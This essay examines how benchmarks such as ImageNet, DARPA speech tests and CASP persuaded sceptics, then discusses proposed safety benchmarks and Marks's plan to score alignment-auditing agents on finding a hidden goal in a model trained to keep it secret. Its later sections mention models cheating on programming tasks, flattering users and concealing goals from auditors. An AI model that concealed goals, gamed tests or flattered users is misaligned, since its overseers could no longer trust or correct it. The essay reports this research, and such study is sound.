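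The causes of progress are easier to separate after 2012. The classification data stayed the same until 2014, while the winning error fell from 16.4 to 6.7 per cent, so the improvement must have come from better methods and more computing rather than more labelled images. The training data did grow for another of the contest's tasks, which was like PASCAL's and had 200 kinds of object. Russakovsky and colleagues compared the same programs on the old and new data. Amsterdam's 2013 program improved from 22.6 to 26.3 per cent with the extra images, and the team's new method for 2014 raised that to 32.0 per cent on the same images. Each addition of data accounted for between 1 and 4 points of the winning score's rise of about 21 points. Data may still have mattered a lot in 2012, since all these programs already had hundreds of thousands of images to learn from.

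The contest mostly helped to persuade sceptics. It had run twice without a breakthrough, so holding a contest was not enough to produce one. But when a neural network did win, the result was very hard to dismiss, because opponents of the approach had entered their own best programs in the same test, and people with no stake in neural networks had marked it. If the Toronto team had instead published the same error rates on data of its own choosing, sceptics would have had good reason to ignore them.

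Vision researchers would probably have adopted neural networks eventually without the ImageNet contest. Koch and Peterson mention that neural networks were making similar advances on other image collections and in language processing. In *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, Li and Krishna (2022) attribute much of the progress to researchers' pursuit of critical shared problems, but Li led the making of ImageNet and is hardly a neutral judge. The evidence supports the more limited claim that data and chips made an old method work, and the contest convinced other researchers of this within a year or two. Nobody can say how much longer that would have taken without the contest, because there is no comparison case.

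### Whether benchmarks narrowed the field

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks also helped turn AI research into a "monoculture" devoted to building ever-larger neural networks. They interviewed 45 people, including officials who had introduced shared tests at DARPA and NIST, researchers at universities and technology companies, and critics of deep learning. They also searched the titles, abstracts and topics of 90,000 papers, published by 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018, for keywords associated with five approaches to AI. They then used a statistical model to estimate how quickly new papers on each approach were appearing and when that rate changed. The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while work on the other approaches stagnated.

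Their explanation starts with researchers' careers. If a paper needs a record score to get published, the safest choice is to slightly modify the method that holds the record. This was especially attractive with neural networks because they kept improving with more data and computing power. A scientist at Apple told them that adding more of both was "the path of least resistance", since the gains might shrink but were guaranteed, whereas nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough. Companies with plenty of data and computers had a strong incentive to encourage this approach. Koch and Peterson estimate that in 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion.

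Researchers also stopped asking for some other kinds of evidence. Early machine learning papers often included a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that could learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these graphs. Mathematical theory lost influence because existing theories could not explain why very large networks worked so well.

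*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the argument, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and large neural networks. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large neural networks excelled at it. The networks were so hard to understand that reviewers found it difficult to judge them in any other way, which made benchmarks even more important. The earlier paper makes most of the same points, but its title gives benchmarks the smaller role of having "set the stage" for deep learning.

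The later version fits the history better. AI researchers had used benchmarks for 25 years by 2012, and Koch and Peterson themselves describe several families of methods that thrived at the same time for most of that period. Benchmarks therefore produced a monoculture only once one method could turn more data and computing into higher scores almost without limit.

It is harder to show that deep learning crowded out other work. In Koch and Peterson's data, research on other approaches stayed roughly level while the field grew rapidly, so its share shrank. That may be partly because researchers gave up methods that worked less well, as a good test should lead them to do. Koch and Peterson's better evidence is that other approaches had advantages that accuracy tables don't measure, such as being easier to explain and needing less data and electricity. People within computer vision complained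 too. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, an article in the online AI magazine The Gradient, said that it had become difficult to publish anything unrelated to neural networks and that the field would probably progress faster with more variety.

Researchers have also converged on a small number of datasets. Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster studied tens of thousands of papers from about 130 research communities, each working on a particular task. In AIhub's interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch said that many communities concentrated on a few datasets, and had done so increasingly since 2015. Researchers still made new datasets for their own tasks, but often preferred to borrow well-known ones from other tasks. Datasets from about 12 of the roughly 400 institutions that had created them accounted for at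 least half of all use.

*DataFinder* (2023), a study of how to recommend datasets to researchers, used a different method and found a similar pattern. In every field it covered, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the field's five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a collection of recordings for self-driving cars. The study identified datasets with automatic rules that favoured certainty over completeness, so it may have missed some obscure ones.

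Koch offered a social reason for the habit. Researchers may know of a dataset that suits their problem better, but they need results on a famous one for their paper to be taken seriously. A whole community could therefore overfit to a few datasets, though Koch said his study had measured only the risk of this, not whether it had happened. Other researchers tested for overfitting directly by building a new test set for ImageNet and running the old programs on it.

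## Why these benchmarks persuaded sceptics

The programs made noticeably more mistakes on the new ImageNet pictures than on the original ones, but their ranking barely changed. ImageNet was therefore a good guide to which method was best, even though the published error rates were too low to predict performance on new pictures. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems relies on results like this one to explain why benchmarks worked. Liberman puts more weight on how neutral scoring helped funders and researchers, and Koch and Peterson on how it ended arguments.

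### Rival explanations

Liberman argues that neutral scoring reassured funders, let researchers test their own ideas constantly and gave them a shared culture. Much of this also applies to ImageNet. But MNIST also had free data and a public table of results, and it did little to convince vision researchers that neural networks could handle photographs. Liberman's account explains why a field keeps improving once it has accepted a test, but it is less helpful on why sceptics believe the result.

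Before the tests, Koch and Peterson write, AI researchers could not agree on whether a good theory should resemble the brain, resemble the mind, follow formal logic or be economical, so no result could count against a rival camp. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said of John McCarthy's work on logic at Stanford, "If he wins it will be nice, but he can't." Officials were no better placed to judge. Koch and Peterson quote a history commissioned by DARPA, according to which grant holders avoided embarrassing one another in front of programme managers, who had to go by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

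DARPA's tests replaced these competing standards with predictive accuracy, which is how often a program gives the right answer on data it has not seen. Koch and Peterson call this "formal" evaluation, in contrast to "organic" evaluation, in which scientists judge work on many qualities through peer review and citation and may take years to agree. They argue that a single standard let researchers settle disputes they could not settle through theory.

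Their best example is speech recognition. They write that in 1987 BBN's hidden Markov model surprised everyone by narrowly beating Carnegie Mellon's rule-based system, and that it won decisively the next year. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told them that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". According to Pallett's records, only BBN's system had trained on the voices it had to transcribe, so the contest was less clean than this account suggests. People interviewed decades later may remember the winner more clearly than the test conditions. Still, about a year later Carnegie Mellon was reporting results for its own hidden Markov system.

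DARPA chose the tasks and paid for the research, so its power could explain that switch even if nobody had changed their mind. That cannot explain ImageNet, because no funder forced vision researchers to take the contest seriously, and Malik had told Hinton beforehand what kind of result would convince them. A single standard explains why both camps agreed on what counted as winning, but not why the losers thought that winning meant anything outside the contest.

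Statistics textbooks tell researchers to lock test data away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and tuned their programs against it for years. Hardt therefore calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they worked because the ranking of the programs stayed reliable even though their scores did not. One of his examples is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, used in more than 15,000 papers. Developers often tried a design on CIFAR-10 before training a larger version on ImageNet, and the two tests largely agree on which programs are better.

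*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, by the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka, similarly concludes that the ImageNet evidence supports claims about which programs are better, but not about how often they will be wrong elsewhere. For error rates to hold for other pictures of the same kind, the test needs a large random sample that developers have not adapted their programs to. For them to hold for other collections, they must stay stable when the pictures, categories and scoring change. A claim about image classification in general also requires a score that reflects how well a program does the job, which the top-5 error does only roughly. A program that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer" gets full marks, while one that suggests two other breeds of schnauzer gets none.

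Most of this evidence dates from 2019 or later, so it cannot have persuaded anyone in 2012, though it shows that the sceptics were right to change their minds. But the Berkeley team had earlier done a small version of the same check, which was much closer to what the sceptics had asked for. It moved the Toronto network to PASCAL and found that the network still beat the older methods. Hardt also warns against taking stable rankings for granted. He thinks the field got away with its habits "mostly by sheer luck" and that rankings of language models are less dependable, partly because nobody controls what each model has trained on.

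### A contest in biology

Speech and vision researchers borrowed methods and habits from one another, so their contests are not independent evidence. Biologists ran a similar contest for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the sequence of amino acids easily, but measuring the shape is slow and often fails. Computing the shape from the sequence would save a lot of work, but a program cannot try every possible shape. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, cites an estimate of 10^300 possible shapes for a typical protein.

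By the early 1990s several groups were reporting rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods did badly in practice. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that researchers had predicted structures they already knew. In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland organised a blind test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), to find out what the methods could do.

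*Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' report on the fourteenth round, describes the procedure. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories are about to solve, or have solved but not published, and release only the sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to submit predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures, knowing each group only by a number. The organisers publish everything and hold a conference. Because the answers are not public when the predictions are due, and some have not yet been determined, CASP relies less on trust than the speech tests did, where the referee had to trust competitors not to misuse the test recordings.

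The main score, GDT-TS, dates from the third round. Software lays the predicted structure over the measured one and compares the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. It calculates the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place, then averages the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre. If 40 per cent of a protein's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 60 per cent within 2, 80 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores 70. According to Lupas and colleagues, a score of about 20 is close to random, and about 50 means that the overall shape is right. Above 80, more and more of the details are right too. The organisers had expected a practical limit of about 90, because the laboratory measurements also contain errors.

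The early results were poor. "Plenty went wrong with these predictions", the organisers wrote after the first round, and in 1997 the New York Times headlined its report "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Later rounds brought some improvement, but Lupas and colleagues say that overall progress largely stopped between the fifth round and the twelfth (2002 to 2016). *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* gives a slightly more favourable account, describing slow gains on moderately difficult proteins while the hardest stayed out of reach. CASP had hidden answers, neutral assessors and regular meetings throughout this period, so these were not enough to produce a breakthrough. But they did show biologists that the field was stuck, which claims made before 1994 had obscured.

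DeepMind entered in 2018 with AlphaFold, which used neural networks. That year the best scores on the hardest proteins rose from around 40 to over 60, although AlphaFold had the best prediction in only about a third of cases. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold2, had a median score of 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions were below 60. Among the 97 groups that took part, AlphaFold2 had the best score on all but four proteins.

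The result was so good that one of the assessors, Nick Grishin, wondered aloud whether the anonymous group 427 had nearly solved the problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas and his colleagues, who were also assessors, checked using a protein whose structure they had been trying to work out from X-ray measurements for almost a decade. Nobody knew the structure, so nobody could have leaked it to group 427. Researchers can interpret such measurements if they start from a sufficiently accurate model of the protein, but nobody had one. Group 427's prediction was accurate enough, and the team readily solved the structure with it. The other groups' predictions had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be much use for this.

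Biologists quickly accepted AlphaFold2's result at CASP14. In November 2020 CASP announced that AI had provided a solution to the challenge. AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, compared the jump in accuracy to reaching 2020's ImageNet accuracies in 2012. AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, won a medical prize in 2023, and in an article on the prize the biophysicist Tobin Sosnick wrote that he kept hearing people say "I alphafolded it". Hassabis and Jumper shared in a Nobel Prize in 2024.

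Researchers who accept AlphaFold2's scores still disagree about what it solved. Koch and Peterson point out that biologists are no closer to understanding how a protein folds. Lupas and colleagues think that whether a solution must include understanding is mostly a matter of semantics, but they acknowledge that a single static shape leaves out how a protein moves and what it binds to.

Scientists set up CASP themselves, which counts against Koch and Peterson's idea that a powerful funder has to impose the standard. But CASP supports the rest of their explanation, because an agreed score did settle a dispute about method. In 2008 the organisers added a category for refining rough predictions because they believed that simulating the physics of the atoms would be essential for very high accuracy. After the 2020 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that this assumption appeared to be wrong.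 It is hard to accuse the organisers of bias here, because the result they published contradicted their own view.

### Tests that failed to persuade

What these three successes had in common does not by itself show why they succeeded, because failed tests may have had the same features. Few people study failed tests. Research communities concentrate on a small number of datasets, so most of the others probably disappear without anyone asking why.

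Researchers have closely examined one disappointing test, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Sociologists used a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years, and invited researchers to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, including school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The answers came from a round of interviews that was not yet public. The 160 entries used methods ranging from conventional statistics to machine learning.

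All of them did badly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone, the best scores were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a layoff. The ranking was also unreliable. For grades, a different entry came first in more than half of the new samples that researchers drew from the test data.

Social scientists hoped the challenge would help show whether people's lives are inherently hard to predict. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that the results cannot settle the question, because the survey had too few families for its 12,942 variables and had missed things that mattered. In later interviews with 40 of the children and their families, researchers found that one teenager had done better at school than predicted thanks to strong support from people outside the immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. People could therefore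 blame either the data or the unpredictability of life, depending on whether they already believed in prediction. The challenge did provide evidence that simple models with a few variables often did about as well as complicated ones.

CASP's first round also disappointed, but its organisers could run another with new proteins two years later, and laboratories kept publishing structures that entrants could learn from. Repeating the Fragile Families Challenge on the same scale would take many years of interviews.

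A test can also fail to persuade even when programs do well on it. *AI off the Rails*, from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, cites the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's observation that researchers reported the accuracy of programs that identify irises and mushrooms, but the programs had no impact on botany or mycology. The researchers seem to have picked these tasks because the data were convenient, rather than because any botanist needed the answer.

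*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks AI developers highlight serve marketing more than measurement. Many are presented as tests of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test mathematics and science. A sceptic has little reason to be impressed by a test that a company chose to advertise. In 2012, by contrast, both camps had entered the ImageNet contest before anyone knew who would win.

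### Necessary and helpful properties

In the table below, "necessary" means that all three successful contests had the property to a reasonable degree and it is hard to see how they could have persuaded opponents without it. Three cases are too few to support a stronger claim.

| Property | Case that supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed right answer | Biologists who disagreed about what AlphaFold2 had solved still accepted its scores | Necessary |
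| Unseen data | CASP began because researchers had "predicted" structures they already knew | Necessary |
| The power to surprise by deciding between rival camps | In 2012 the best programs with hand-designed features lost to a neural network on the same images | Necessary for settling a dispute |
| Rankings that hold elsewhere | The Toronto network also beat older methods on PASCAL | Necessary |
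| Room to improve | MNIST's best methods were too close together to separate | Necessary |
| An independent scorer | CASP's assessors did not know whose predictions they were marking | Helpful |
| Disclosed methods | Speech researchers learned from the winners at each meeting | Helpful |
| Cheap repetition | Speech researchers could test a small change within hours | Helpful |

The agreed answer does not have to be perfect. CASP's 2020 round included three proteins whose structures laboratories had measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method for inferring atoms' positions from their response to magnetic fields. For two of them, AlphaFold2's prediction fitted the raw measurements at least as well as the laboratory's structure, according to *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures*. In one case, researchers used the prediction to revise the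 official answer. Biologists could correct the answer because they agreed on how to check it, much as speech researchers can check a transcript by replaying the recording.

Unseen test data matter most when a result is startling. Researchers used CIFAR-10 productively for years although its test images were public, but they were mostly choosing between similar designs. When a newcomer wins by a wide margin, its rivals will ask, as Grishin did, whether it had access to the answers.

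An independent scorer makes that question easier to answer, but the speech researchers ran the 1987 tests at their own sites and managed without a fully independent scorer. Independence probably matters more when competitors have more to gain from cheating.

Biologists accepted AlphaFold2's result before DeepMind had published a full description of the method, so a result can persuade people without full disclosure. Disclosure is more useful for helping other groups build on a success. By 2020 other groups had surpassed the original AlphaFold's 2018 performance, probably helped by what DeepMind had revealed about it. CASP also persuaded people with only one official test every two years, although competitors could practise on published structures in between.

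Organisers can only partly check for room to improve before they launch a test. They can make sure that existing methods fall well short of a perfect score, but they cannot know whether anyone will do better. Scores in the Fragile Families Challenge were far from perfect, and nobody knows how much a better method could improve them with the same data. Between 2002 and 2016, biologists could not have been sure that better methods would raise CASP scores either.

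## The case for shared tasks in safety research

Some safety researchers hope that shared tests will not only show which methods work but also attract people to the field and guide what they study. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside, its first employee, make this case in the center's *Devising ML Metrics*, drafted in 2022. They argue that metrics drive machine learning because researchers choose problems on which they can show progress, so anyone who wants a new subfield to grow has to define a metric for progress in it. Hendrycks had done this for capabilities when he helped create MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models.

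### Rules for designing a benchmark

Hendrycks and Woodside warn that most ideas for benchmarks fail, because a benchmark needs several qualities at once. It has to be easy to use, cheap to run, hard to game, relevant to a real problem and within reach of new methods. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each requirement, it would have only a 33 per cent chance of meeting all five. Researchers also prefer tests that others already use, so popular benchmarks become more popular.

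One of their rules is to report as few numbers as possible, ideally one. Even if a benchmark has eight very different parts, they want its designers to average the results, because people will not remember or report eight scores. The score should also have a clear floor and ceiling. On an exam with four choices per question, random guessing scores 25 per cent and a perfect candidate scores 100. Adding a human expert's score helps newcomers see how good a result is.

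The starting score should be low. If existing systems already get 90 per cent, researchers will assume that little remains to be done, so designers should remove the problems those systems can solve. They should also publish a simple method and a better one that beats it, to show that progress is possible. This partly addresses a problem that CASP's organisers faced for years, when nobody could be sure that better methods would raise the scores.

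The remaining rules are meant to make a test easy to start using. Designers should write clean software, avoid combining several kinds of data that few people know how to handle, and do without human judges once the test is finished. Judges are expensive, and Hendrycks and Woodside think that needing them suggests the designers have not worked out what good performance is. The rule against judges seems too strict, because researchers highly valued NIST's text-retrieval evaluations, which used human assessors to judge what each group had found.

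Reducing safety to one number can also hide how severe the failures are. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. In the others, a mildly offensive reply and usable instructions for a weapon could each count as one failure.

Most of these rules would help a benchmark become popular, but popularity doesn't make its results convincing. Hendrycks and Woodside do not ask designers to hide the test data or to have someone independent score the results. Their main safeguard against gaming is peer review, backed up by good research from people who know the benchmark well.

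### How many items a 1 per cent gain needs

Hendrycks and Woodside also want a benchmark to detect a 1 per cent improvement reliably, which they say usually takes at least a few thousand test items. Small gains matter because many of them can add up to a large one, as in speech recognition.

The number of items matters because a test contains only a sample of the questions its designers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically strays from the one that an endless supply of similar questions would give:

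standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of items)

A program that scores 50 per cent has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points on 300 items and 0.7 points on 5,000. If two programs take different tests, the gap between their scores is less certain than either score, because both scores contain errors. If they take the same test, researchers can compare them item by item, which removes some of the noise because programs tend to get the same items wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in this way and found that the standard error of the gap is usually about the same as that of a single score.

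The table applies these formulas to two programs that each score about 50 per cent. Errors and gaps are in percentage points, and a gap is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Test items | Standard error of one score | Smallest significant gap, different tests | Smallest significant gap, same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
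| 5,000 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

So a few thousand items are not quite enough to detect a one-point gap between two unrelated models. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, even a two-point gap on a test of that size is often within statistical noise. Researchers need still more items to be fairly sure of detecting a real gain. In one of Miller's examples, a test needs about 1,000 items to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point gain. By the same formula, detecting a one-point gain would take about 8,700 items.

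The rule works better for comparing two versions of the same program, which agree on most items. Suppose a change corrects 90 answers out of 3,000 and makes 60 right answers wrong. The score rises by one percentage point, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2 per cent of the time. On 300 items, the same proportions would give nine corrected answers and six spoiled ones, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 60 per cent of the time.

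Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are often much smaller than this. Wang notes that leading ones often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and one has fewer than 100. Researchers can partly compensate by running each task many times and averaging the results. On a set of 164 programming problems, averaging and item-by-item comparison together cut the smallest detectable gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4. But repetition only averages out the randomness in a model's answers, and cannot show how the model would have done on other problems.

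### Competition between companies

Even if safety benchmarks would be useful to everyone, it may not be in anyone's interest to build them, which is why some advocates predicted that there would be too few good ones. A researcher can win recognition more safely by setting a record on a famous test than by spending a year on a new one that others may ignore. AI companies have the models and the expertise, but they may not want to publish a test that makes their products look bad, and their rivals may distrust any test they publish. Governments have better motives but often lack the technical skill. Safety benchmarks are also hard to design. To test whether a model is honest, for example, someone first has to decide what it means for a model to believe something.

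These advocates think benchmarks could lead companies to compete on safety as they now compete on capabilities. Companies want their models to impress people, and benchmarks help determine what people find impressive. If customers and journalists cared about a safety ranking, a company could gain by coming top. The competition could also cross borders, since a researcher in China can try to beat an American score without any agreement between the two governments. Regulators and auditors could later use the same tests.

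Safety benchmarks are no longer scarce, but few look for unforeseen failures. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues found, 170 tested only for kinds of failure that their designers had defined in advance, such as giving in to a known trick. Only two looked for failures that nobody had foreseen.

The Center for AI Safety has tried to increase the supply of good benchmarks by offering prizes. Its SafeBench contest split $250,000 among eight winners from nearly 100 entries, according to *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, a 2025 issue of the Center's newsletter. Half of the winning benchmarks measure abilities that could be dangerous, such as breaking into websites or understanding biological laboratory procedures. Such tests can reveal risks in a model, but getting the top score on them does not make a model safer.

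There is little sign so far of the hoped-for competition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but few do so on "responsible AI" benchmarks, a category that includes safety, fairness and privacy. AI News reported that most entries in the index's table of these results were blank, and that only one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the benchmarks. This is consistent with the argument about companies' motives, but it weakens the argument about competition. Companies can compete on a shared test only if they take it and publish their scores, so someone also has to persuade or compel them to do so.

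### A score for alignment auditors

In August 2025, Marks made a narrower proposal that covered only alignment auditing. He compared alignment research with parts of machine learning where, he says, everyone knows what counts as progress. Researchers who design language model architectures try to lower the perplexity a model reaches when it is trained as efficiently as possible with a given amount of computing power. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, try to raise the average reward those programs earn in standard environments. Researchers could game either number, for instance by building assumptions about the test environments into an algorithm. Marks says this doesn't matter much in practice, and that these fields manage without a council of senior researchers to rule on which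 gains are real.

He contrasts this with an imaginary alignment researcher trying to explain her job. She says a method that stops models cheating on programming tasks would be good, but might not count as real progress unless it also stopped them flattering users. She would have to know how the method worked before she could tell.

Marks thinks the lack of a progress metric harms the field in four ways:

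1. It is hard to grow, because people outside it cannot see what the work consists of and newcomers do not know what to do.
2. Researchers cannot tell which approaches are paying off and deserve more investment, so they argue about it instead.
3. They defer to a small group of "thought leaders", who have limited time, disagree with one another and may be wrong.
4. A research team cannot easily tell whether its own project is going well, and may learn only from how people receive the finished paper.

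DARPA's programme managers faced the second of these problems when they had to judge AI projects partly by how nervous the grant holders looked. Speech researchers faced the last one until they could rerun a scoring program within hours of changing a recogniser.

Marks's solution builds on Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which had come out less than two weeks earlier. Anthropic had previously asked teams of people to find a hidden goal in a model trained to keep it secret. Each person can do this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few experts to keep forming new teams. An auditing agent, a language model that investigates another model, can start afresh as often as researchers like. Researchers give the agent a set of tools, count how often it finds the hidden goal, then change the tools and count again.

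Anthropic's agent found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts. The figure rose to 42 per cent when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. The most useful tools searched the model's training data or examined its internal workings.

Marks concluded that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise an auditing agent's success rate on a standard set of test beds. His example is "fuzzing", which adds random noise to a model's internal signals in the hope of bringing out information that its normal output doesn't reveal. Researchers have tested this and similar techniques in different ways, so nobody can tell which is best. Under his proposal, they would give each technique to the same agent and measure how much its success rate improved.

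### The shortage of test beds

Marks claimed only that the agent's success rate has "the right shape" for a progress metric, and said that a lot of work remains before anyone can rely on it. Above all, researchers need more test beds. When he wrote, the only good one for open-ended audits was the model with the hidden goal, and nobody had made a public copy. He estimated that building it took 8 to 12 person-months, but thought he could make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months.

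Having only one test bed also weakens the statistical evidence. Anthropic could run its agent thousands of times and learn precisely how often it finds this particular goal, but it would still have a sample of one for drawing conclusions about hidden goals in general. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same model, and acknowledged that this might make the results unrepresentative. AuditBench, with its 56 models, has since eased the shortage of test beds.

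Some of Marks's worries would remain even with more test beds of the same kind. Tools that work on planted faults might fail on natural ones, so he suggests also testing agents on released models with known problems, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users too much. The person who writes an agent's instructions may also know the fault and accidentally give the agent a hint. He expects researchers will have to keep changing the test beds as AI changes, whereas Hendrycks and Woodside want benchmarks that never need updating, so that scores stay comparable over time.

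Two other alignment researchers raised further problems in comments on Marks's essay. Ryan Greenblatt, who broadly supported the proposal, worried that the test beds would differ too much from the cases he most fears. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so questioning them works well, but he does not expect it to work in those cases. Fabien Roger expected most auditing techniques to succeed either almost never or almost always on a given model. He would therefore look for tools that obviously help a lot, and thought that raising an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent mattered much less. If he is right, auditing researchers do not yet need tests that can detect a 1 per cent gain.

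### Whose work the score should guide

Hendrycks mainly wants to win over outsiders. He says he and three colleagues wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a list of research topics, for academics, and that many of them would not have been receptive to a full discussion of whether AI could destroy humanity. In the Alignment Newsletter, he said that solving these problems would take thousands of researchers and that more than a third of the machine-learning research community should work on safety. A benchmark suits this plan because people who don't share its designers' worries can still try to raise the score. But they are also less likely to notice, or care, if the score stops measuring what the designers worried about.

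Marks also wants the field to grow, but his metric is mostly for people who already work on auditing. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that even they should learn to judge research for themselves instead of pursuing somebody else's score.

The advocates also need different kinds of score. Competition between companies requires a score for models, while Marks proposes one for methods. Hendrycks and Woodside are closer to Marks, since they want designers to show that a new method can beat a simple one.

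AI agents that do research, like those in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, have recently started using these scores too. They can try far more ideas than people can, but they need a way to tell which ones worked.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a flawed safety benchmark is better than none. Some people who hope for competition between companies think it probably is, because critics can point out its flaws and companies will have built up safety teams in the meantime. Marks thinks that bad metrics are worse than no metrics. Both could be right about the people they have in mind. A company that chases a flawed safety score might otherwise have spent the money making its models more capable, but a safety researcher who chases the same score would probably have been doing other safety work.

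## The case against ranking safety research by score

People object to ranking safety research by score for two different reasons. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, thinks the most important discoveries change what researchers want to measure, so nobody can choose the right score in advance. Other critics accept scores in general but think existing safety tests are too crude to rank anything reliably, so a better test would answer their objection but not Ngo's.

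### Ngo's argument with Marks

Marks proposed judging auditing tools by how much they help an AI agent find planted faults, and called for a "numbers-go-up science". Ngo replied in comments that the phrase was an oxymoron. He cited the historian Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework, and revolutionary science, in which they replace the framework. Ngo thinks great science is mostly revolutionary. He argued that nobody can use a number to compare a new framework with an old one, because the two describe the world in different terms.

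Ngo thinks this matters especially for alignment. In his view, the alignment problem is serious largely because machine learning researchers try to raise scores instead of looking for deep explanations of how AI systems think. If alignment researchers did the same, they would neglect the explanations they ought to contribute.

Marks replied that understanding and measurement are not opposed. Someone who claims an insight can prove it by solving a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945 by causing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He accepted that researchers may not know which problem an insight will solve until they have had it, but he thought naming good problems in advance was better still, because they can guide other people's work. If Ngo feared that a change of framework would make those problems irrelevant, his objection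 applied to all concrete problems, whether or not their solutions produce a number.

Ngo answered that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to say beforehand what it should solve. Biologists before Darwin could have listed plenty of unsolved problems, but predicting which of them evolution would solve would have been about as hard as coming up with the theory. He was happy for researchers to keep such lists, but he objected to picking one measure and pushing it as high as possible. If physicists had done that after Galileo, he argued, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they could not have known which numbers mattered.

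Ngo also defended most of what Marks had listed as harms. He argued that newcomers are unsure what to work on because the subject is confusing, and that giving them more confidence would make their research worse. In his view, researchers disagree about which approaches are paying off because nobody knows yet, and outsiders find the field hard to join because its ideas have moved far from theirs, as happens in any quickly advancing field. Marks had complained that researchers learn whether a project went well only from how people receive the paper. Ngo said that great researchers can tell for themselves, and that they get plenty of feedback from reality whatever their colleagues think. He concluded that bad metrics are worse than no metrics because they mislead people.

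Marks strongly agreed with this conclusion and added that bad concrete problems are also worse than none. He said he sometimes sends irritable messages to researchers who propose them. He was proposing one particular metric and wanted to hear what was wrong with it, not encouraging everyone to invent their own. Ngo had imagined somebody telling Einstein to give up his thought experiments about riding light beams and choose a metric for theories of physics. Marks, apologising for his haughtiness, replied that he saw himself as the Einstein in this story, because he had thought deeply about auditing before deciding what to measure.

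He also found a gap in Ngo's argument. Young sciences may well be full of confusion and disagreement, but that does not mean an advance that clears up some of the confusion is harmful.

Marks won the narrower argument, because Ngo never explained why an auditing agent's success rate is a bad measure. Ngo's appeal to feedback from reality is also less convincing for alignment than for physics. Another commenter on Marks's essay pointed out that such feedback works when people can easily check a result. Where checking is hard, everyone else has to trust the few experts who can do it, and a good test would reduce that dependence. The commenter also described alignment as mainly an engineering project, in which progress can come well before theory.

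### What past tests show about Ngo's objection

The history of image recognition is evidence that scores can compare frameworks. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalled a lot of stigma around deep learning. He said researchers started to change their minds only after seeing striking results on a benchmark they broadly understood. Hand-designed features and neural networks were rival ideas about how to build a vision system, and the ImageNet contest compared them with one number. This worked because both camps wanted a program to name the object in a photograph. But the contest could not have scored a discovery that changed what researchers wanted vision programs to do.

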